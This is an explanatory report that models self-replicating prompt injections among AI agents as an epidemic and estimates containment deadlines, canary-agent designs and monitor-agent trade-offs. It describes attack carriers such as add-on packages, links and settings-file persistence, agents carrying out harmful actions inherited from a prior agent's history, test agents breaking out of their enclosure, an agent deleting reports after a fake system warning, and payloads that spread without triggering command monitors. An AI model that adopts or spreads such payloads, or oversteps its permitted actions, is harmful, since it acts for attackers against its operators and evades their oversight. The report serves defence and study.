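# Quarantine, contact tracing and sentinel surveillance for prompt exploits that spread among AI agents

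## How prompt exploits spread between agents, and how public health contains an epidemic

A self-replicating prompt injection is text that makes an AI agent follow an attacker's instruction and pass the same text on to other agents. Researchers built early examples in laboratories in 2024 and called them worms, after the programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. Epidemiologists rely on three tools to contain an outbreak: surveillance, often through a few chosen sentinels, to notice it early; contact tracing, to find whom a patient may have infected; and isolation and quarantine, to keep the sick and the exposed away from everyone else. All three have plausible counterparts among agents. An operator, meaning the person or firm that runs an agent, could set up decoy agents to catch a malicious text early, use logs to work out which other agents read it, and disconnect those agents.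 How well this would work depends first on how the text spreads.

### Agents, and why they follow instructions they find

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The program gives the model a task, and the model's reply may contain a request to use a tool, such as opening a mailbox, searching the web or running a command. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the task is done. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "agent" in roughly this sense, for a system that plans and acts over several iterations. The agents in that paper ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging apps, memory files and a command line. By default, OpenClaw wakes each agent every thirty minutes to check whether anything needs attention,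 so an agent can read a message and act on it with nobody watching.

Much of the text an agent reads, such as emails and web pages, comes from strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction, called the payload, into such text, and the agent wrongly treats it as coming from the person it works for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes the attack as social engineering, similar to phishing. NIST, the US standards institute, also calls it agent hijacking.

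Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data. A database can receive a command and a customer's name through different channels, so it treats the name as a name even if it looks like a command. A language model receives the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, a stranger's email and the output of every tool as a single run of text, and as Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWorm*, all of that text influences what the model writes next. Developers label the parts and train models to give less weight to instructions that turn up inside an email, but the training doesn't work in every case, and an attacker can search for the exceptions. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* traces the weakness back to the Morris worm of 1988, which also exploited an overlap between data and control. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI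 admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI accepts that language models cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones.

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection, though. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell for targeted attacks more than 30% of the time in late 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) described an automated attacker that the company had trained to break its own models. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest model at the time, failed against 0.05% of the attacker's direct prompt injections. GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker, so the test resembled its training. The model also resisted more than 97% of attacks on several benchmarks of indirect injection, where the payload sits in a web page or a developer tool. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI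 security, described an independent test in which outsiders emailed an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and tried to make it leak a secret. None of their 6,000 attempts succeeded.

These tests give a rough idea of the adoption probability, the chance that an agent starts to act on a payload it has read. That chance can range from well under one in a hundred to about one in three, depending on the model, the attacker and the date. None of the tests measured whether an agent would copy the payload onward.

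### The infection cycle and its carriers

A payload spreads from one agent to another in four steps. The agent reads it (exposure). The model treats it as an instruction (adoption). The agent may then store it somewhere it will read again, such as a memory file or its own settings (persistence). Finally, the agent puts a copy where another agent will read it (onward transmission), which starts the cycle again. For example, an email assistant might open a message with hidden text telling it to copy the whole message into its reply, which the recipient's assistant then opens.

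The mail example works without the third step, persistence, but persistence affects how long an agent stays infectious. If a payload exists only inside one conversation, the agent is infectious until that conversation ends. If the payload sits in a file the agent loads at every start, the agent is infectious until somebody finds the file. Zhang and colleagues count an agent as infected only if the payload persists, runs by itself at each start and spreads without further help from the attacker. A looser definition suits containment better. It counts an agent as infected if it has adopted the payload and can pass it on, and as exposed if it has read the payload, whether or not anything followed.

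The carrier is whatever brings the payload to the next agent, and it can be anything agents read. Examples include emails and chat messages, shared documents, code comments, web pages that one agent links to and another opens, and the memory and configuration files where an agent keeps its notes and standing instructions. Carriers can also be "skills", add-on packages that agents install from public marketplaces to gain new abilities. An infected agent can recommend a skill to its peers.

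Carriers differ in how faithfully they copy a payload. A link or a package delivers the same text every time, because the payload sits on a server and the agent passes on only the address. When an infected agent writes the payload into a message, its language model may paraphrase the text or lose part of it. Zhang and colleagues found that this drift was the main reason chains of infection died out, so the carriers that copy most exactly are probably the most dangerous.

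### What laboratories have shown

The first well-known demonstration was Morris II, named after the 1988 worm. Elgan explains in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* that researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit wrote a prompt that a model would reproduce in its own output. They tried it on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA, targeting email assistants in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues consider the demonstration narrow because the infection spread only one step and ended once the poisoned email dropped out of the material the assistant looked up.

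Later that year, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) moved from single assistants to groups of agents. In the first experiment, several agents worked in a line, one reading a document that contained the payload and the others planning, summarising and editing. The experiment compared a payload that copied itself with one that only told the first agent to repeat an order to the second. When each agent saw only part of the preceding conversation, the plain payload rarely got beyond two agents, and only the self-copying one went further. However, in the data-theft version, which needed agents with different roles to cooperate, the plain payload did better by about 8% as the group grew when every agent could see the full conversation, probably because copying the text gave each agent one more thing to get wrong. GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models tested, ignored the payload more often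 than GPT-3.5 Turbo did but carried out the attacker's orders more accurately once it had adopted them.

In their second experiment, which was more like an epidemic, Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that met in random pairs and talked, and infected one agent in each town. The payload reached every agent after 4.7 rounds on average in the town of 10, and after about 11 in the town of 50. The number of infected agents rose almost exponentially, then levelled off as uninfected agents ran out, following the logistic curve of a textbook outbreak. Each agent recalled only its three highest-scoring memories at a time, and the payload had a feature that raised its own score. Without that feature, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

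Epidemiologists distinguish those two outcomes by the reproduction number, R, the average number of others that one case infects. An outbreak grows while R is above 1, until new hosts become scarce, and shrinks and ends if R stays below 1. With the same agents, town and conversations in both versions, changing how long the payload stayed in memory was enough to move R across 1. This suggests that such an outbreak might be contained without making every agent immune.

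Both of those studies used small artificial set-ups and models that are now old. AgentWorm is the most thorough test so far on software that people actually run. Zhang and colleagues attacked unmodified OpenClaw, which had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. They assumed an attacker with no special access, who could post in chat channels, publish an add-on package and put up a web page, as anyone can. They tried three routes (a web link, an add-on package, a direct message) with three kinds of payload (one that collected information about the host computer, one that wasted its resources, one that took further orders from the attacker) on five language models, for 2,250 trials in all. The attack succeeded in 63% of all trials and in 82% of those that used packages. In separate runs the infection spread from agent to agent over as many as five steps with no further help from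 the attacker. An adapted version infected agents on a second framework, Hermes Agent, at comparable rates.

If every exposure carried a 63% chance of infection, an infected agent would need to reach only two others for R to pass 1 (2 × 0.63 = 1.26). But the figure is an average over models that behaved very differently, some of which filtered out dormant payloads well. The infected agent could also make repeated attempts and send persuasive follow-up messages, so the chance per message was presumably lower. The agents ran with default settings on an isolated private network. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the worm completely, but none of the real deployments surveyed had the critical controls switched on.

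The newest evidence comes from OpenAI, which published "Self-replicating prompt injections exist" on 25 September 2026. According to *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), from the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS, OpenAI found the injections in June while training GPT-5.6 against its automated attacker. In addition to causing some harm, the attacker had to make the model repeat the injection in an output that others could read. In the simplest case, an assistant answered an email and quoted the whole message, including the injection, in its reply. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes a false system warning that led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file. It also describes a test on the workplace chat service Slack, in which a chain of messages drew the agent away from its task step by step until it reposted the injection.

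The victims in the email and file cases were research versions based on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, but the Slack victim was GPT-5.5, so the weakness was not limited to small models. However, every tool call was simulated, and Cross notes that OpenAI's examples show one agent reproducing the text but no second agent being infected, so the finding covers only one turn of the cycle. It also shows that an automated search finds self-copying payloads when rewarded for them, so an attacker would not need unusual skill in wording. OpenAI has since made replication one of its attacker's standing goals in training and expects later models to resist better.

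*Agents of Chaos* points partly the other way. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, for two weeks in a live laboratory with real email accounts and shared chat servers. Twenty researchers tried to break them. Many attacks worked, and the researchers list the spread of unsafe practices between agents among the failures. But when a tester tried to have a prompt injection broadcast to other agents, the agents refused, and the researchers recorded the episode as the identification of a policy violation. The researchers chose their method because a single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a single refusal is little evidence of how often agents refuse. The testers also had no automated attacker like OpenAI's to search through wordings. Still, the episode shows that exposure to an exploit does not always lead to infection.

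As of early October 2026, no one has publicly confirmed an outbreak among agents in ordinary use. CBINEWS reports that OpenAI has seen no sign of self-replicating injections outside model training. In August 2026, the security writer Miessler's *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* still treated such a worm as a future event, likely once enough people have connected AI to their email and texts. Injections that don't copy themselves already affect commercial products. In September, the firm Zenity Labs disclosed flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce that let a poisoned web form hijack an agent and steal customer data. Salesforce had already repaired them.

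Two other kinds of event are easy to mistake for an outbreak. In the first, from July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke out of their enclosure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cross notes that no hostile text from outside had steered them. The second is a model copying itself. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* covers research in which Anthropic had a model move between devices on an emulated network and set itself up on each. A self-copying model is a whole program that needs its own computing power, whereas a payload is a few lines of text that spreads through agents other people already run and pay for.

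The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that prompt exploits are not spreading between agents, because hardly anyone is tracking them. If a payload quietly copied itself through a few hundred mail assistants, each owner might see only one odd reply.

### How public health contains an epidemic

Health authorities face the same trouble at the start of an epidemic, when the first patients look like isolated cases of something ordinary. Their tools make most sense in terms of what drives R. To a first approximation

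R = c × p × D,

where c is the number of others that an infected host exposes per day (or, for agents, per hour), p is the chance that an exposure takes, and D is how long the host goes on exposing others. Vaccines lower p in people, and better training lowers it in models. Surveillance, tracing and isolation work on c and D. Suppose an infected agent exposes two others an hour and each adopts the payload one time in ten. R then reaches 1 after five hours, and an operator who finds and disconnects infected agents faster than that, on average, will see the outbreak shrink.

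Health authorities find cases through surveillance, the continuing collection and study of data about a disease. Under universal surveillance, every doctor and laboratory is asked to report every case, as in many countries for measles. Sentinel surveillance involves watching a small number of sites or hosts closely. It is cheaper, and often quicker and more detailed, but it gives a trend instead of a full count and can miss an outbreak that starts far from any sentinel. Sentinels may be clinics that test patients with influenza symptoms every week, or they may be animals. From the late 1970s, authorities in Florida kept flocks of chickens outdoors and tested their blood for St Louis encephalitis, a mosquito-borne virus that can inflame the human brain. Chickens make good sentinels because the virus seldom makes them ill and never multiplies enough in their blood to infect more mosquitoes.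 A decoy agent would likewise need to give warning of an exploit without spreading it.

Contact tracing starts from a known case. In forward tracing, tracers ask the patient whom they met while infectious, then find those people, warn them, and test or watch them until the danger has passed. Backward tracing looks for the source of the patient's infection. It is especially useful when a few sources cause most of the cases, since a source that infected one known patient has probably infected others. The best-known success of forward tracing came in October 1977, when Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in the Somali town of Merca, fell ill with what proved to be the last naturally occurring case of smallpox. Health workers tracked down the people he had met, watched them, and vaccinated widely in the town, and no further case followed. Smallpox was unusually easy to trace because its rash was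 plain to see, patients rarely infected anyone before they felt ill, and about two weeks separated one generation of cases from the next.

Epidemiologists distinguish isolation, which separates people known to be infected, from quarantine, which separates people who have been exposed and may be infected, for as long as symptoms could take to appear. Isolation did much to end the SARS epidemic of 2003. Patients were most infectious well after their symptoms began, so hospitals that isolated them promptly prevented most of the onward spread. An early quarantine began in 1377, when the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, made travellers from plague areas wait a month outside the city. The wait that later became customary was forty days, and the word "quarantine" comes from *quaranta*, Italian for forty.

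Quarantine is faster than isolation because it requires only a record of contact, not a diagnosis, but it also confines more healthy people. In Toronto in 2003, the public health department identified about 100 contacts for quarantine for every resident who had SARS, and nearly all of those contacts turned out to be healthy. Quarantining healthy agents would be less wasteful in one way, since a disconnected program does not lose wages or get lonely, although its owner loses the work it was doing. But it is harder to decide how long an agent's quarantine should last. Health officials base the length of a quarantine on a disease's known incubation period, whereas a payload has no such period and can stay in a memory file for months, then take effect the next time the agent reads it.

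## How fast containment must act

Writing the duration D as a rate turns the formula R = c × p × D into a deadline. Suppose time runs in cycles. In each cycle an infected agent contacts k other agents, and each of them adopts the payload with probability b. Over the same cycle, operators clean or disconnect a fraction g of the infected agents, which is the clearance rate. Early on, when almost every contact is with an uninfected agent, each infected agent produces kb new infections per cycle, while infected agents drop out at rate g. Infections therefore grow as long as kb exceeds g. An agent stays infected for 1/g cycles on average, so

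R = kb / g,

and R passes 1 exactly where kb passes g.

Growth slows once infected agents start running into others that already carry the payload. If a share i of all agents is infected, only a fraction 1 − i of contacts can lead to a new infection. The outbreak levels off when new infections match clearances, kb(1 − i) = g, which gives a steady infected share of

i = 1 − g / (kb).

Epidemiologists call this the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, because a cleaned agent can catch the payload again. The model also makes the simplifying assumption that any agent is equally likely to meet any other.

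Holding the reproduction number R below 1 ends an outbreak, but the outbreak may still be large. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) defines R for agents as contact rate times adoption divided by recovery rate, and calculates the average total size of an outbreak. If all agents are alike, the average is 1/(1 − R), counting the first case, which gives 2 agents at R = 0.5 and 20 at R = 0.95.

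### A projection for 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues used the SIS model to project how their worm would spread through 40,000 OpenClaw agents with k = 5. They took b from their experiments, using 0.84 for Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant model they tested, and 0.40 for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant. They tried a clearance rate of 0.05, meant to represent occasional manual oversight, and one of 0.50, where operators find and clean half of all infected agents every cycle. The plain formula gives higher infected shares than they published, and much higher ones at the 0.50 clearance rate.

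| Model | g | kb | R = kb/g | Steady share, plain formula | Steady share, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.05 | 4.2 | 84 | 98.8% | about 97% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 40 | 97.5% | about 95% |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.50 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 88% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 4 | 75% | 37% |

The gap arises because Zhang and colleagues converted amounts per cycle into continuous rates, replacing kb with ln(1 + kb) and g with −ln(1 − g). With those substitutions, their figures are correct. Under the conversion, one infected agent becomes 5.2 after a cycle (itself plus 4.2 new ones), and the new ones start spreading only in the next cycle, whereas in the plain formula they start at once. Which version is more realistic depends on whether an agent can pass on a payload in the same cycle it arrives. Near the threshold, the choice can determine whether the outbreak persists.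 With one contact per cycle, b = 0.63 and g = 0.50, the plain formula gives R = 1.26 and a steady infected share of about 21%, while in the published projection the outbreak dies out.

The paper also labels kb "R0" and reports values of 4.20 for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.00 for Kimi-K2.5. The textbook R0, or basic reproduction number, is R at the start of an outbreak, when everyone is still susceptible. It covers a case's whole infectious life, so it equals kb divided by g. Zhang and colleagues calculate this separately, getting 21 to 32 at the slower clearance rate, and explain that the label on their curves is shorthand. But a reader who takes 4.2 for the textbook value will underestimate the problem, and may also wrongly think that an outbreak needs kb above 1. With kb = 0.5 and g = 0.05, R is 10.

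The inputs could be too high or too low. Nobody has measured k, so 5 is an assumption. The 0.84 success rate allows up to three attempts per target, each with up to eight conversational turns; on the first attempt, the worm succeeded against Minimax-M2.5 62% of the time. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues counted a success only if the harmful command also ran, and a payload can spread without that. Agents on Kimi-K2.5 passed the payload on in 55% of trials, but the projection used 40%.

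To keep R below 1, operators must remove infected agents in less than 1/(kb) of a cycle on average, the deadline at which g equals kb. If a cycle lasts a minute, the deadline is about 14 seconds (0.24 of a cycle) at kb = 4.2 and 30 seconds (half a cycle) at kb = 2. With the converted rates, the deadline at kb = 4.2 is looser, about 36 seconds, which corresponds to clearing 81% of infected agents every cycle.

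The equations of Zhang and colleagues support the claim that clearing half of the infected agents per cycle is too little, but that clearing slightly more than four-fifths would be enough even for the most compliant model. This is narrower than their conclusion that frequent cleaning cannot by itself prevent an ecosystem-wide infection. Whether anyone could clear that many agents depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the projection doesn't specify. It would be a demanding job for a security team if a cycle is a day, and only software could do it if a cycle is a minute.

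### Spread before isolation

The clearance rate treats every infected agent as equally easy to find at any moment. In practice, someone has to notice the infection first, and the agent may infect others in the meantime. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, studied this problem for human diseases a year after SARS. They used θ (theta) for the proportion of transmission that happens before symptoms appear, or from people who never develop any. If health workers isolate every patient the moment symptoms start, only that proportion remains, and the reproduction number falls from R0 to R0 × θ. Isolation alone can therefore stop an outbreak only if

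θ < 1/R0,

meaning that each patient infects fewer than one other person before falling visibly ill. Any delay between symptoms and isolation raises θ.

Fraser and colleagues estimated that SARS had an R0 of 2 to 4 and a θ below 11%, so it met the condition easily. Smallpox, with an R0 of 4 to 10 and a θ of up to 20%, might not meet it, but they predicted that isolation and effective tracing together would control the disease. They estimated θ at 30% to 50% for pandemic influenza, and expected it to be hard to control even with 90% quarantine and tracing. For HIV, where θ was above 80%, they found that isolation and forward tracing would have done little to control the early pandemic.

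Suppose an infected agent would pass a payload to 4.2 others, and half of this spread happens before its operator isolates it. Isolation alone would contain the exploit only if θ, the share of spread that happens before isolation, were below 1/4.2, or 24%. At 50%, each infected agent still infects 2.1 others on average, so tracing must stop about 52% of those new cases before they transmit (1 − 1/2.1). If operators isolate only nine in ten infected agents, the average rises to 2.3 and tracing must stop about 57%.

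These figures are optimistic. Fraser and colleagues warn that simple formulas overestimate what tracing achieves when isolation is incomplete, sometimes substantially. Tracing starts from isolated cases, so it misses the contacts of patients who are never found. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* describes a more pessimistic COVID-19 model, in which tracing and isolation stopped transmission at an R0 above 2.5 only if less than 1% of transmission occurred before symptoms.

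For a payload that stays in an agent's settings, Fraser's condition reduces to the earlier deadline. In all 90 of Zhang and colleagues' persistence trials, the payload was still there after five restarts. With such a payload, R0 has no natural ceiling, and θ, the share of potential spread that occurs before isolation, becomes very small. Their product stays finite and equals kb multiplied by the delay before isolation. It falls below 1 when the delay is shorter than 1/(kb), which is 0.24 of a cycle at kb = 4.2.

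The nearest thing an AI agent has to a symptom is suspicious behaviour, such as an unexpected command or a strange message, and a payload need not cause any that an operator would notice. When Zhang and colleagues stopped their agents from running unapproved commands, none of the harmful commands ran, but 70% of the attacks still led to onward spread, compared with 76% without the restriction. They call the resulting agents asymptomatic carriers. An operator who watches only for harmful commands would miss this spread, so θ would be close to 100% for that operator. This is one reason to use canary agents, though their own delay in raising the alarm still counts against the deadline.

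### From days to seconds

How fast an outbreak grows depends largely on the generation time (Tg), the average time between one infection and the infections it causes. Fraser and colleagues approximate the time it takes cases to double as ln 2 × Tg / (R0 − 1), and put Tg for influenza at about three days. With an R0 of 2, cases would double roughly every two days, and one case would become 40,000 in about a month if nothing slowed the spread.

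Computer worms are much faster because they can spread without anyone doing anything. The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within 10 minutes. At the initial rate, each infected machine found a new victim about every 12 seconds. Slammer reached its peak scanning rate, over 55 million internet addresses per second, after about three minutes. According to the researchers' announcement, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, Slammer spread so quickly because it didn't wait for replies, so each copy could send as fast as its processor and network connection allowed. In a later article, Paxson, Savage and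 colleagues concluded that Slammer had spread too fast for any human response.

An agent payload can't spread as fast as the fastest network worms, because a language model has to read it and write something before it moves on. A slower worm is a better guide. In July 2001, Code-Red infected almost 360,000 web servers in fourteen hours, and in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues used it to simulate what containment would have required. They defined reaction time as the interval from infection to effective blocking, including the time needed to detect the worm and warn all participants. They compared blacklisting with content filtering. With blacklisting, participants refuse all traffic from machines known to be infected, which is close to isolating infected agents one by one. With content filtering, participants block any traffic that contains the worm's code, whichever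 machine sends it.

To hold a Code-Red-like worm to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours, blacklisting had to react within 20 minutes and content filtering within 2 hours. Both figures assume that every network took part and received each warning at the same moment. The rule derived above also gives 20 minutes for blacklisting. Code-Red tried about 10 random addresses per second, and with 360,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion addresses, an infected machine hit a new victim about once every 20 minutes. Blacklisting each machine before then keeps R below 1. By the same rule, blacklisting would have had to react to Slammer within about 12 seconds.

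Filtering allows more time than blacklisting because the first detected case is enough to identify all later ones, whereas a blacklist needs a new entry for every infected machine. Moore and colleagues note, however, that if each copy of the worm looked different, filtering would work no better than blacklisting. Operators of AI agents could also filter out a link or an add-on package that carries a payload, but an exact filter might miss a payload that each model rewrites in its own words.

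Faster worms left less time to start either blacklisting or filtering. At 100 probes per second, ten times Code-Red's rate, blacklisting had to start within 3 minutes and filtering within 18 minutes to keep infections to 10% of vulnerable machines. At 1,000 probes per second, filtering had to start within 2 minutes.

Containment depended on coverage as much as speed. With a two-hour reaction time, Code-Red still reached more than 25% of vulnerable machines when three-quarters of customer networks filtered it. Filtering by the 40 largest internet providers, which carry most of the traffic between other networks, kept it below 5%. But against a worm ten times faster, filtering by the 100 largest providers could not hold infections below 18%, even if they reacted in under a second. The worm spread through the 0.3% of paths between networks that those providers did not cover.

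Code-Red also shows how slowly people clear infections. Most of the affected computers went without a fix for sixteen days, and thousands still lacked one six weeks later. Moore and colleagues concluded that administrators could not routinely intervene in less than 24 hours.

### How long a generation takes among agents

No one has measured a generation time for prompt exploits outside a laboratory, because no one has confirmed an outbreak in ordinary use. The closest thing to a measurement comes from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which tracked a payload through a simulated population of agents. The median interval between an agent's infection and the infections it caused was 10 time steps, and the middle half ran from 7 to 16. But a step is a turn in the simulation's schedule, with no fixed length in seconds, and the researchers inferred who had infected whom from the timing.

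The median generation time was the same for every model tested, because it mostly reflected how often the schedule gave each agent a turn. This suggests that operators have some control over it. They can't easily change how a model responds to a payload, but they can decide how often an agent runs and how many messages it can send each time.

Zhang and colleagues published one trace with clock times. An infected agent sent the payload to a second agent, which wrote it into its own settings file 25 seconds later. A third agent then joined the chat, and the second agent sent it the payload 90 seconds after its own infection. This single example came from an isolated test network and was chosen to illustrate the attack, and its timing depended partly on when the third agent joined. For a rough sense of scale, if the generation time were two minutes and R0 were 2, infections would double about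 every 83 seconds, and one case would become 40,000 in about 21 minutes.

Agents within a single automated workflow can exchange messages even faster. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a system of six agents to analyse financial documents, and a run with 15 messages between agents took 4.8 seconds. This was a baseline run without an attack, used to measure how much time their defences added. A payload that had to persuade each agent over several turns would take longer.

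Several things would slow the spread in ordinary use. If an agent acted only when OpenClaw's default timer woke it every thirty minutes, a payload would wait fifteen minutes on average before the agent read it. Some payloads also do nothing until the next session starts, which might be days away, although the worm in the trace didn't need a restart to spread. Zhang and colleagues add that the heavy traffic in real chat channels makes a payload less prominent, and that people in the channel might notice an odd request and step in.

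Requiring human approval is probably the most effective way to slow an exploit, since an agent that must ask before sending a message can't spread it faster than its owner reads requests. But owners can easily loosen this requirement. Zhang and colleagues cite an operator who did so after finding that approving actions took 20 to 30 minutes a day. Even with the requirement in place, an owner who approves requests out of habit slows the payload but doesn't stop it.

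### How readily agents adopt what they read

The deadline 1/(kb) depends as much on b as on the number of contacts, and measurements of b vary widely. Paul and Nandy found that payloads succeeded in 31% of attempts when they arrived in messages from other agents, and in 43% when they arrived in tool output, such as retrieved documents. They tested older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). For each type of attack they reported the highest rate among the three, so the figures lean towards the worst case.

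Newer models can also be vulnerable when a harmful instruction reaches them as work already under way. Wu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, built RogueHandoff-20, a benchmark of 20 scenarios such as releasing software, handling medical records and approving refunds. The agent received an ordinary task in one condition and an outright harmful request in another. In the third, it took over from a previous agent that had already inspected the relevant data and was about to carry out a harmful action, and the only new instruction was "Continue". A modified model with weakened refusals had written the previous agent's history in advance. The researchers counted a case as harmful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action.

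The four models in the main comparison caused harm 0% to 5% of the time on normal tasks and 40% to 95% of the time after taking over an unsafe history. Willingness to follow harmful requests doesn't fully explain the increase. DeepSeek V4 Flash carried out 40% of the direct harmful requests but 85% of the inherited ones, and GLM-5.3 carried out 20% of the direct requests but 55% of the inherited ones. Qwen3.8-27B already carried out 90% of the direct requests, so its rate had little room to rise.

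The amount of history the agent received also mattered. When Wu and colleagues cut the history short, DeepSeek V4 Flash did no harm, though mostly because it stalled or ran out of time rather than because it fixed the problem. The smaller GLM model did harm in 6 of 60 shortened cases, and all six histories included a complete request to use a tool. A half-finished action seems more persuasive than a long passage of reasoning in favour of it. If so, a payload passed on in a shared task list or work log might take hold more often than the same text in an email.

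None of these percentages can be used directly as b in the formula. RogueHandoff-20 ran each scenario once per model and condition, and even 0 harmful results out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The unsafe histories were synthetic, and the test covered only one handoff, not whether the second agent would pass the instruction to a third. Wu and colleagues say that contact rates, recovery rates and R0 still need to be measured in a working group of agents.

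An exploit that agents rarely adopt can still cause a long outbreak. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the longest chain of infections came from one of the less susceptible models. Given enough agents and time, even a modest chance of passing on the payload kept the chain going.

Even so, each reduction in b lengthens the deadline in proportion. With five contacts per cycle, the plain formula gives the following limits on the average time from infection to removal:

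| Adoption probability b | If a cycle lasts 1 minute | If a cycle lasts 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 14 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 0.40 | 30 seconds | 15 minutes |
| 0.05 | 4 minutes | 2 hours |
| 0.01 | 20 minutes | 10 hours |

In the top left corner of the table, everything from detection to disconnection has to be automatic. In the bottom right, a person could handle these steps if someone was on duty and the alarm came early. Operators can move down the table by choosing models that resist injection better, and perhaps by warning agents about a payload already in circulation. They can move right by making agents check their messages less often, but this slows their work.

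## Canary agents and other early warning

The deadlines in the table above start at the moment of infection, so the longer an operator takes to notice an outbreak, the less time remains to respond. Sentinel surveillance could shorten that delay. An operator can deploy a canary agent, the counterpart of a sentinel animal, so that malicious text will reach it. The canary agent does no useful work, so its infection does little harm, and the operator learns that working agents are at risk. A canary marker, by contrast, is a distinctive string that someone plants in content and later looks for in logs, for instance to find out who operates an agent.

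No published study appears to have deployed a network of canary agents and measured how early it gives warning. The closest work may be *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), which borrows the cohort study from epidemiology. It enrols agents, records what they do and encounter as they work, and looks at what happens afterwards. But those agents are ordinary workers, not bait. Other studies give some idea of what canaries could do by measuring how AI attackers respond to decoys, how well a model can spot attacks in other agents' messages, and how much earlier well-connected people catch flu.

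### What a canary agent would do

A canary has to read the same things as the agents it protects. In a company whose agents handle email and chat, the canary would have a mailbox on the internal mailing lists, belong to the group channels, and open the documents and links it receives. If working agents install add-on packages, some canaries should install them too, because packages were the most successful attack route for Zhang and colleagues. The canary follows a fixed routine, such as summarising each message and filing the summary, so the operator knows what a healthy canary does.

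Software outside the model records every text the canary reads, every tool call it attempts, every message it tries to send and every change to its memory and settings files. The model shouldn't keep this record itself, since a payload could make it leave things out.

Copying is the clearest reason to raise an alarm. If an outgoing message repeats a long stretch of an incoming one, or passes on a link that the canary's routine doesn't call for, the canary may be carrying something that spreads. An unexpected edit to a settings file is also suspicious, because the worm of Zhang and colleagues stored itself there. An unnecessary tool request is weaker evidence, because models also make such requests by mistake.

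To check an alarm, the operator could give the captured outgoing message to a fresh canary. If the second canary also tries to send the text on, the payload can replicate. The operator can then search other agents' messages for that text.

The canary must not infect other agents. Florida's chickens met this condition naturally, but an agent has to be designed to meet it. The simplest method is to replace its sending tool with one that reports success to the model but only writes the message to a log. However, some payloads, such as Zhang and colleagues' worm, work through a back-and-forth conversation, and a canary that never replied might not catch them. The operator could let the canary reply privately to the agent that wrote to it, after software has removed any copied text. Some risk would remain, because the model might paraphrase the payload.

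Canaries in separate containers, which are closed-off environments on a shared computer, can still exchange data if the containers share a network. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents and tried out one that uses a coding agent called mini-SWE-agent. By default, it placed its containers on a shared network, and a program in one container could read a file that another was serving. Disconnecting the receiving container blocked the transfer, and the container could still run commands locally. A canary needs a connection to call its model, so the operator should allow that one and block the rest.

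### Monitor agents and decoy tools

A monitor agent inspects the messages that other agents exchange. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a security layer built from such agents, which they first proposed in 2025. The name "Sentinel Agent" can mislead readers who know the term from epidemiology, where a sentinel chicken gives warning by catching the virus. A Sentinel Agent is supposed to judge messages without acting on them.

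Gosmar and Dahl suggest that a monitor can sit beside a single agent, act as a gateway for all messages, or listen to a shared channel. A gateway can block a message before delivery, but it delays every message. A listener adds no delay but can raise an alarm only after the message has arrived.

Gosmar and Dahl tested a listener on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. A small open model, Gemma 4 12B, caught 419 of the 500 attacks, including 160 of the 200 prompt injections, and wrongly flagged 57 of the 500 harmless messages. Four simple text-matching rules together caught only 130 attacks, all from the easiest group. The false alarm rate might be lower in ordinary traffic, because they wrote many of the harmless messages to be confusing. The synthetic attacks may also have been easier for a model to spot than attacks written by people.

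Even a modest false alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 messages were attacks, a monitor with these error rates would catch about 84 of them and flag about 11,400 harmless messages, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Inspection also took 9.5 seconds per message on a laptop, about two-thirds of the 14-second deadline for the most compliant model in the table above. Faster hardware would help, but a monitor that reads every message will always use more compute than canaries that make up 1% of the agents.

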